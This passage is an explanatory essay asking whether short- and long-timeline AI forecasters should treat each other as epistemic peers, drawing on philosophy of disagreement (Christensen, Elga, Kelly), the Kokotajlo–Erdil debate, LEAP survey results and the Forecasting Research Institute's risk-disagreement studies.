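# Should short- and long-timeline AI forecasters treat each other as epistemic peers?

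## What epistemic peers are and why AI timelines raise the question

People who follow artificial intelligence closely disagree about when it will match or surpass human experts, and they often still disagree after long and friendly argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, have argued about it for years. When they met again in November 2026 on Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes every human expert, in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

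Each knows the other's argument. Erdil attributed most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates rapidly even with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil put the chance of that within three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than half. In an earlier online exchange, *AI Timelines*, they had looked for an event that would change one of their minds. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers needed to build and run his experiments. By Kokotajlo's account, he answered "probably within four years" and Erdil answered "probably not within fifteen".

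Two people can know each other's reasons, discuss them, and still forecast timelines a decade apart. Should each treat the other's forecast as a reason to change his own? Philosophers study the general form of this question in the epistemology of disagreement. Much of their answer depends on whether the two people are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well placed to judge.

### What a timeline is

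An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability or impact. It represents a forecaster's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A single date such as 2027 or 2040 is shorthand for this distribution. For example, two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, might each have a timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work.

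| AGI arrives by the end of | Ana's credence | Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2029 | 50% | 5% |
| 2032 | 70% | 10% |
| 2039 | 85% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 65% |
| 2070 | 97% | 90% |

Ana thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2029, so 2029 is her median. Her 80% interval runs from 2027, by which she gives AGI a 10% chance of having arrived, to 2045, by which she gives it 90%. Ben's median is 2039, and his 80% interval runs from 2032 to 2070. Ana is a short-timeline forecaster, who puts most of her probability on the next few years, and Ben is a long-timeline forecaster, who puts most of his on dates a decade or more away.

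Ana's and Ben's medians differ by ten years, but the size of their disagreement depends on the date. Their probabilities that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 differ by 45 percentage points. The gap falls to 25 points for 2045 and seven for 2070. Ana also thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2033, so she has not ruled out a timeline like Ben's.

A single date can also be ambiguous, since it may be a forecaster's median or the year they consider most likely. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by the time of publication. The team shared the view that the scenario's year was at or near the single most likely one. This is a weaker claim than calling it the median, because someone can give 2027 a 12%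 chance, give no other year more than 10%, and still have a median well into the 2030s.

### Who counts as a peer

The term "epistemic peer" comes from the philosopher Gary Gutting, who in 1982 used it for people alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, added a requirement about evidence, defining two people as peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly compares this equality to being "the same height", which depends on how finely one measures. Everyday standards are loose enough for some pairs of people to qualify.

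*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) uses a less demanding definition. You count someone as a peer about a claim if you think that, if the two of you disagreed about it, you would be equally likely to be mistaken. Peers in this sense need not have the same evidence or talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight factors that affect how well placed a person is to judge a claim, including background knowledge, time spent, distractions and bias, and notes that a shortfall in one can offset an advantage in another.

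The words "should the two of you disagree" matter because someone can be your peer in general reliability without being your peer given a disagreement. In the encyclopedia's example, Taylor knows as much about global warming as you do and respects the expert consensus as much as you do, and you think the two of you are equally likely to judge correctly whether warming is happening. But you also think that if Taylor denied it, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was the one who was wrong. Ana could likewise consider Ben as good a forecaster as she is until he forecasts 2039. The independence principle addresses whether she may then rate him as less reliable. It requires you to judge a rival's reliability without relying on your reasoning about the disputed question.

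The choice of definition matters because people who disagree about anything complicated almost never have the same evidence. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, imagines two veteran metaphysicians with similar training who know the literature, meet at conferences and write to each other about their dispute. Even these two would know only partly overlapping sets of arguments. To close the gap, they would have to read the same books and keep matching logs of how they spend their time. If evidence includes intuitions and experiences, they cannot close the gap at all, because describing an intuition to someone does not give them that intuition. King concludes that strict peers who know they are peers are rare.

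AI forecasters are further from the ideal than the metaphysicians. Participants in *AI Timelines* noted that a minority of AI company staff build agents on models that nobody outside has seen. Ana and Ben are therefore almost certainly not peers under Kelly's definition, but this doesn't settle the question, because knowing that Ben's evidence differs from hers doesn't tell Ana whose is better. King himself warns that doubt about whose evidence is better extends to the disputed belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with body weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you have to decide much as you would if they did. The looser sense of "peer", someone about as likely as you to judge the question correctly, is therefore the useful one for forecasters.

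### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). You and four friends finish dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45.

Christensen adds conditions that make the two of you peers. You have divided many bills this way and usually agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is unusually tired or has had noticeably more wine or coffee than the other. Neither of you felt more or less sure than usual about this sum. Christensen concludes that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45 and, a little more tentatively, that you should end up about equally confident in the two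 answers.

Some arithmetic shows why the two answers are roughly level. Suppose each of you gets such sums right nine times in ten, your errors are independent, and two wrong answers never coincide. On average, you will disagree on 19 evenings out of 100. You will be right on nine of those, she will be right on nine, and you will both be wrong on one. Before she spoke, 90% was a fair credence in $43. Once you know that you disagree, the fair credence is nine in 19, or about 47%, for both your $43 and her $45.

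Her answer adds nothing to the printed total or the rules of multiplication, so it is mainly evidence about whether you have made a mistake. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has assessed their evidence rather than about the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who works out correctly from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving a person feeling clear-headed, and that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it seems reckless for her to fly on as confident as before. A rival's AI forecast can suggest both that you have misread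 the evidence you share and that there are facts you have not seen.

Conciliationism is the view that when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, you must move your credence toward theirs. Its defenders start from cases like the bill and extend the verdict to harder ones. Christensen, for example, considers two meteorologists with the same data, the same models and equally good records. After some judgment calls about which past patterns today's weather resembles, one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks each should move toward the other's forecast, unless one has some special reason to claim an advantage. The general view has many critics, and Justin (2025), who defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, notes that one philosopher has already written its "obituary".

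On the equal weight view, the strongest common form of conciliationism, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. If your credence in some claim is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.3, you both move to 0.5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the compromise is between credences, not between the contents of the claims. The two diners don't have to believe that the shares are $44, which they may both be able to rule out. Likewise, Ana and Ben don't have to believe that AGI will arrive in 2034. They would move their credences in AGI by the end of 2029 from 50% and 5% to 27.5%. Elga states the view more generally. Your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned before thinking the issue through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If you rated the other person above or below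 yourself beforehand, that probability will not be one half.

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your credence after learning that a peer disagrees. Kelly defended a strong version, on which the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not tend to make it irrational to keep your belief once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments. Supporters of the steadfast view can still accept that you should revise your credence in the restaurant bill case. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* records wide agreement about that case and quotes Kelly's later admission that such examples make conciliationism "seem quite compelling". The remaining dispute is about how far the lesson of that case applies to other disagreements.

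### How forecasting differs from the bill

The friends could check the bill in seconds with a calculator, and they know they are equally good because they have done so on past evenings. Nobody can check an AGI forecast soon, and the event will happen at most once. The weather forecasters can at least be compared over many days. One common way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. If it rains, the forecaster who said 55% scores 0.2025 and the one who said 45% scores 0.3025; if it stays dry, the scores swap. One day is almost no evidence of which forecaster is better, and it takes hundreds of days to tell. Because AGI forecasts can't be scored repeatedly like this, Kokotajlo and Erdil looked for a nearer event to disagree about.

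Unlike the diners, who disagree about one number, forecasters disagree about whole probability distributions. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* complained that people plan too much around a median year and too little around the spread of possibilities. Focusing on a single year can also exaggerate a dispute. The dates 2027 and 2040 make Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views sound far apart, but the dates also refer to different events. When asked for the probability of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to Patel, both agreed that this was not a huge difference.

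Dividing a bill also takes only one skill, which both friends have, whereas forecasting AI takes several, which different people tend to have. Some forecasters run AI agents every day. Others know how slowly businesses adopt unreliable tools, which is why many skeptics in *AI Timelines* expected real-world effects to come late. Superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy on many short-term questions, mostly about world events, may know little about machine learning but a good deal about how often dramatic predictions fail. It can be hard to tell who has more expertise even of a single kind. When someone in *AI Timelines* remarked that AI company employees have the most hands-on experience, another participant replied that most of them work on other things, and claimed to have more practice with agents than they did.

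These differences set the order in which a forecaster like Ana has to work. She first checks that she and Ben are answering the same question, because otherwise there may be nothing to reconcile. Then she judges how reliable he is by comparing what each of them knows and how well each reasons, without using her own forecast as the standard, and looks for track records that would justify unequal weights. Before she counts how many people hold each view, she has to discount borrowed opinions, since ten people repeating one person's forecast are closer to one opinion than to ten. She can then combine the distributions and decide whether she has good enough reason to keep her own forecast instead of the combined one. Finally, she reports her forecast so that others can see which part came from her own reasoning and which came from Ben.

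## Checking who disagrees and whether they answer the same question

Patel opened the November 2026 podcast by telling the guests that Kokotajlo believed AI "is likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo immediately corrected him. He thought humans would probably lose control to misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals differ from what people intended) within a couple of years unless somebody substantially slowed down the AI companies, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then. The correction changed the event being forecast and added a condition. Patel made this mistake even though he had interviewed Kokotajlo before, so Ana could easily make the same kind of mistake about Ben.

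To avoid it, she writes out both forecasts in full before she compares them. She notes which event each forecast is about, the date by which it is supposed to happen, when each of them made the forecast, and what they assumed about the world in the meantime. She also checks what type of number each of them gave, since even a percentage may not be a probability. The gap between her and Ben may shrink or grow once they answer the same question.

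### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to fully automate their research, slightly more likely than not in 2027, though perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably speed up a lot. Faster research would soon remove the weaknesses of current AI, such as its need for huge amounts of data, and AIs would overtake the best human experts. Erdil mainly doubts the speed-up. He told Patel that a software-only singularity might mean ten years of progress in six months, and he thought the evidence was too weak to make that likely.

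Erdil's two probabilities are for slightly different questions. His 10 to 20% was for a software-only singularity within three years, by November 2029. The figure of around 20% in Patel's written summary is for any intelligence explosion by the end of 2028, including one that relies on many more chips. Kokotajlo is above 50% on both questions, so he and Erdil do disagree, but these figures don't measure the gap to within ten points.

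Erdil's 2040 median for full automation is compatible with his 10 to 20%, because that percentage describes only the fast end of his distribution. He also expects AI to keep improving before 2040. For 2027, he predicted AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than that. Both thought a 20% chance was already high enough for society to need a workable plan, and that antagonizing China was a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. They disagreed about how well AIs would treat humans once they far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Ana should keep that dispute separate from the question of timelines. If Ben sounds relaxed because he expects AIs to be kind, his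 timeline may still be as short as hers.

### Different events under one name

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people may be timing when they talk about AI timelines:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
- some impact in the physical world
- a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI taking over AI research, with humans out of the loop
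- a visible AI takeover
- the death of every human

The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would be willing to give up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an "automated coder" exists when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

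In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

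Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the two milestones need different evidence. The AI Futures Project treats the move from superhuman researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more research milestone. People with long timelines usually think this move depends on things faster AI research can't supply, such as data from fields outside AI. If they are right, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is of little use for predicting when AI will outdo experts in everything else. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but takes no firm position on it, and also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as the forecast assumes.

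An example with invented numbers shows how this can help Ana and Ben. Suppose both think that AGI can arrive by the end of 2029 only if a superhuman AI researcher comes first. Ana gives the researcher a 67% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, gives AGI a 75% chance of following by the deadline, which makes her overall forecast about 50%. Ben's numbers are 50% and 10%, which make his 5%. If Ben adopted Ana's first number, his forecast would rise only to about 7%, but if he adopted her second, it would rise to about 38%. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the second number, and they could spend months discussing whether the researcher will arrive in time without reducing it much.

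Forecasts of economic events also depend on how the economy responds to what AI can do. Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their timelines in 2025, when both worked at the research institute Epoch AI. Erdil's median for economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett also thought AI capable enough for growth of 30% a year was 10 to 15 years away, or less, but he put the growth itself 20 years away or slightly more. He was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would make the economy grow that fast. At 75%, he would have to be 67% confident in the capability before he could be 50% confident in the growth, so his median for the growth has to come later. Erdil similarly insisted on specifying "timelines on what", and gave about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job.

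In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts they surveyed made different economic forecasts mainly because they disagreed about this last step, what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. If Ben's forecast is really about growth, he and Ana may expect much the same AI capabilities.

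Small changes in a question's wording can also change forecasts. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, it asked some when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, yet the two median dates were 69 years apart.

### Conditions and dates

Several of the most alarming forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project attached this condition to its 2027 forecast. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, "absent any slowing down". Mowshowitz points out that timelines lengthen if companies or governments slow or pause progress.

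Forecasters who agree can appear to disagree if one gives a conditional forecast and the other an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and 10% if somebody does. If she also thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Someone who gives 45% with no conditions may agree with her about everything. The condition also affects how to judge the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecast. If companies did pause, an uneventful 2027 would be little evidence of whether the forecast was right.

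The date of a forecast matters because people revise their forecasts, sometimes quickly. In mid-August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues reported that the team's timelines had become only slightly shorter. On 30 September, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about the same probability that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. By November he thought it slightly more likely than not that this would happen in 2027 alone. Erdil's timelines have also shortened. His median for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away in late 2023 and about 30 years away in 2025, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 14 years away. If Ana quotes what Ben told her last spring, she may be arguing against a view he no longer holds.

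### Medians, modes and the year 2050

People easily mistake a most likely year for a median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) about the scenario's date "to prevent misunderstandings". When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander had given the team's medians for the intelligence explosion in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and other members' were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance that things move at least that fast. A reader who took 2027 for the team's median would think the team put that chance at 50%.

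The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. When it began in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

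Wave 8 defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same post instead defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition requires more skill and sets no cost limit, so even people quoting the same survey should state which definition they mean.

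Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

The median of 2050 is conditional because it excludes the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

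| A majority agrees that AGI exists by | If this happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. This happens when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. If probability builds up evenly between those years, the overall median is around 2057. Ben's 2039 is an overall median, so comparing it with LEAP's 2050 understates the gap by about seven years.

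In the table, Ben gives AGI a 50% chance by 2039, while the LEAP experts' median is 20%. His timeline is therefore long compared with Ana's but short compared with the experts'. The same seems true of Erdil, whose 2040 median is for full automation, which appears to be a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI.

The 2057 figure only approximates any one person's view, because it combines medians that may come from different people. If one panelist gives AGI a 60% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050, another gives 80% and 2080, and a third gives 95% and 2035, the panel's medians are 80% and 2050, a combination none of them gave. A panelist who gives AGI only a 30% chance before 2100 has no overall median this century, but their conditional year still counts toward the panel's median. To find the typical expert's overall median, LEAP's researchers would have to calculate each person's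 first.

A single median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts during the first waves came from differences between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts could therefore settle every disagreement and still be very unsure what will happen.

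### How a share of votes became a probability

In one of its first questions, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of its panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. For the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer, the average expert answered 23%. The research team reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

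Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so a panelist's best answer is the average share they expect across possible futures. Panelists with very different beliefs can therefore give the same answer. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, which is 23%. Another panelist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but expects only 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His best answer is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, which is also 23%.

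The team accepted the criticism and corrected the paper and its public summary, which now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted mistakenly giving a probability instead of a share of panelists, and others may have done the same, so the 23% probably still mixes answers to two questions. The researchers chose their wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and a panel vote gives them something to score forecasts against.

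The labels also caused problems. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less than this had to choose "slow" as the nearest match because there was no lower option.

Wave 8's AGI question also relies on the panel's future verdict, but it asked for a probability, so the 80% is the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2040.

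### Job titles are a poor guide to timelines

Ben's job is not a reliable guide to his view. People often assume that AI company staff expect AGI soon, while economists and generalist forecasters expect it late. But Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has one of the longer timelines among people who debate the question in public. When he and Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, they had much of the same information, yet they estimated that their timelines differed by a factor of about three. They thought this was roughly as large as the gap between Barnett and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

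LEAP's early surveys found little difference between professions. The researchers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The heads of AI companies are an exception, since Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

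Superforecasters no longer fit their reputation for caution very well. Their conditional median for AGI is three years earlier than the experts', a small difference given that the experts' middle 50% runs from 2039 to 2065. In Wave 8, they also predicted an earlier date for a nearer milestone, when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

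Both groups have raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who responded both times.

| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
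|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. But about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Superforecasters still expect slightly less impact from AI than experts do, but they expect AGI slightly sooner. So if Ben were a superforecaster, Ana would have to ask which event he meant before she could tell whether he disagreed with her.

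## Judging a rival forecaster without assuming your own forecast

Suppose Ana has confirmed that she and Ben mean the same thing by AGI. She gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and he gives it 5%. She now has to decide how good a judge he is. She would be assuming her own forecast if she argued that Ben doesn't understand AI because he expects AGI in 2039, when it will probably be here in about three years. Ben would make the same mistake if he argued that Ana has fallen for the hype because she expects AGI in 2029, when it is probably more than a decade off.

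Both arguments are circular, because each assumes the forecast that the other person disputes. Ana would judge anyone who expected 2039 the same way, however much they knew. A beginner could use this kind of argument to dismiss every expert in a field.

### The independence principle

The independence principle rules such arguments out. Christensen writes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that when you decide whether someone else's belief should change your own, you should evaluate their credentials "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your initial belief. The rule covers Ana's reasons as well as her conclusion. If she expects AGI in 2029 because she thinks AI will soon automate AI research, she can't judge Ben less reliable for doubting that it will.

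Ana may still use facts about how she and Ben reasoned. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, returns to the restaurant bill and supposes that your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and that tonight's total contains three. You may then trust your own answer more than hers, because you are using the figures on the bill without assuming that you added them up correctly. Likewise, Ana may take into account that Ben spent ten minutes on his forecast, or that she extended a trend line, a method with a record she can look up, but not that her trend line reaches AGI in 2029.

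Under Elga's version of the rule, your probability of being right should match what you would have expected before thinking the issue through. So Ana can ask herself who she would expect to be closer if she knew only that she and Ben disagreed by a decade and how each had made their forecast. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the one who was wrong in a disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong when you do disagree on a hot day.

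Ana formed her views on AI years before she met Ben, so she has no earlier opinion of him to consult. Elga answers that "before" can mean "apart from" as well as "earlier than". You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what you have read in the tabloids, even if you read them before you had any opinion of her. Ana can similarly ask what she thinks of Ben apart from her reasoning about AGI.

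Elga argues for the rule mainly by considering what would happen if you broke it repeatedly. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, nobody tells you which horses won, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you were right. After 100 disagreements, you would be more than 99.9% confident that you had been right in most of them, and would conclude that you were the better judge, even though you had only compared your answers with hers. Forecasters can easily make this mistake, because they may argue about AGI for years without any result to correct them.

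### When the other view seems absurd

One objection is that some opinions are wild enough to count against the person who holds them. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate that each share is $28, and she calculates $280. You should obviously trust your own answer more, even though you had thought you were equally good at sums.

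Elga replies that the rule already allows this. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if you disagreed and her answer struck you as insane, she would probably be the one who was wrong. Your reaction is one of the circumstances of the disagreement. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of your past disputes like this, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right.

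AGI disputes often look like this second case. Some people with short timelines find it absurd to expect decades of delay, and some with long timelines feel the same about AGI in three years. Ana may give weight to her feeling that Ben's view is crazy only if such feelings have been reliable before, and she has no past arrivals of AGI to test them on.

Christensen adapts another objection, about repeated disagreement, from Kelly. In a meteorology seminar, you meet a student who seems sensible, but he disagrees with you about one claim, then another, then two dozen more. It seems reasonable to conclude that he is a bad meteorologist rather than to lose confidence in everything you believe about the weather.

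Christensen uses an example about almanacs to show that you can reach this conclusion without breaking the independence principle. You know that your almanac is right 98% of the time. 99% of other people's almanacs are just as reliable, but the remaining 1% come from a terrible publisher and are right only 1% of the time. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false claim, your confidence in that claim should fall from 98% to about 60%. If it also contradicts yours on a second, unrelated claim, the chance that the stranger has a terrible almanac rises from 20% after the first contradiction to 86%. Your confidence in the first claim should then recover to about 93%.

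This works because the claims are unrelated and you had separate grounds for thinking your own almanac was sound. But Ana's disagreements with Ben about AGI, economic growth and job losses by 2035 are closely related. If he is wrong about how fast AI will improve, he will be wrong about all three, so they count as little more than one disagreement. If Ben is as sure of his own soundness as Ana is of hers, he can also use the same argument against her.

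The independence principle may also seem to demand too much. Christensen imagines a man in an aluminum-foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his morning waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes almost everything you believe, including that you are sane. If you set aside everything he disputes, you have nothing left to judge him by, so it may seem that you must treat him as an equal.

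Christensen thinks someone's disagreement should move you only if you have neutral reasons to rate them as highly as yourself. Lacking neutral reasons to rate them lower isn't enough. You have no neutral reason to rate the man in the hat that highly, but you do for the friend at dinner, who has done sums correctly for years. So Ana doesn't have to give every stranger's timeline as much weight as her own. But if she knows that Ben is careful, honest and well read on AI, she can't ignore that just because of the date he gives.

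### Ann and Beth

Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

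Elga uses the example to answer the objection that the equal weight view would require people to give up nearly all their convictions. He argues that on complicated subjects, people rarely count someone who disagrees with them as a peer, even someone they consider intelligent and well informed.

Ann assumes that she is right about souls and rights when she assesses Beth's judgment, though Beth disputes those views too. Elga defends her against the objection that she should treat the whole cluster as one large question and set it all aside. If she did, he argues, there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's judgment, just as there is no fact about what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from your belief that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether Ann thinks mathematicians make good moral judges depends on her own moral views.

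Christensen doubts that so little would remain, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks that the pressure to compromise should fade gradually as a disagreement widens, whereas on Elga's account it seems to vanish once there is no longer a fact about Ann's opinion. Elga accepts that if Ann and Beth shared much of their political outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to give Beth's view a good deal of weight.

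### Whether timeline forecasters are like Ann and Beth

If Ana and Ben are like Ann and Beth, each may have little reason to respect the other's forecast without assuming their own. The best evidence comes from two projects that brought together people who disagreed about AI. Both projects were mainly about the risk of catastrophe, so they provide only indirect evidence about timelines.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The groups still remained far apart on AI. The experts put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

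In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intense follow-up project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

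For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
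| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

If both groups had moved to the midpoint between their opening medians, they would have ended at about 12.5%. Instead, the concerned group moved five percentage points and the skeptics hardly moved. Even the five-point shift is weak evidence of persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

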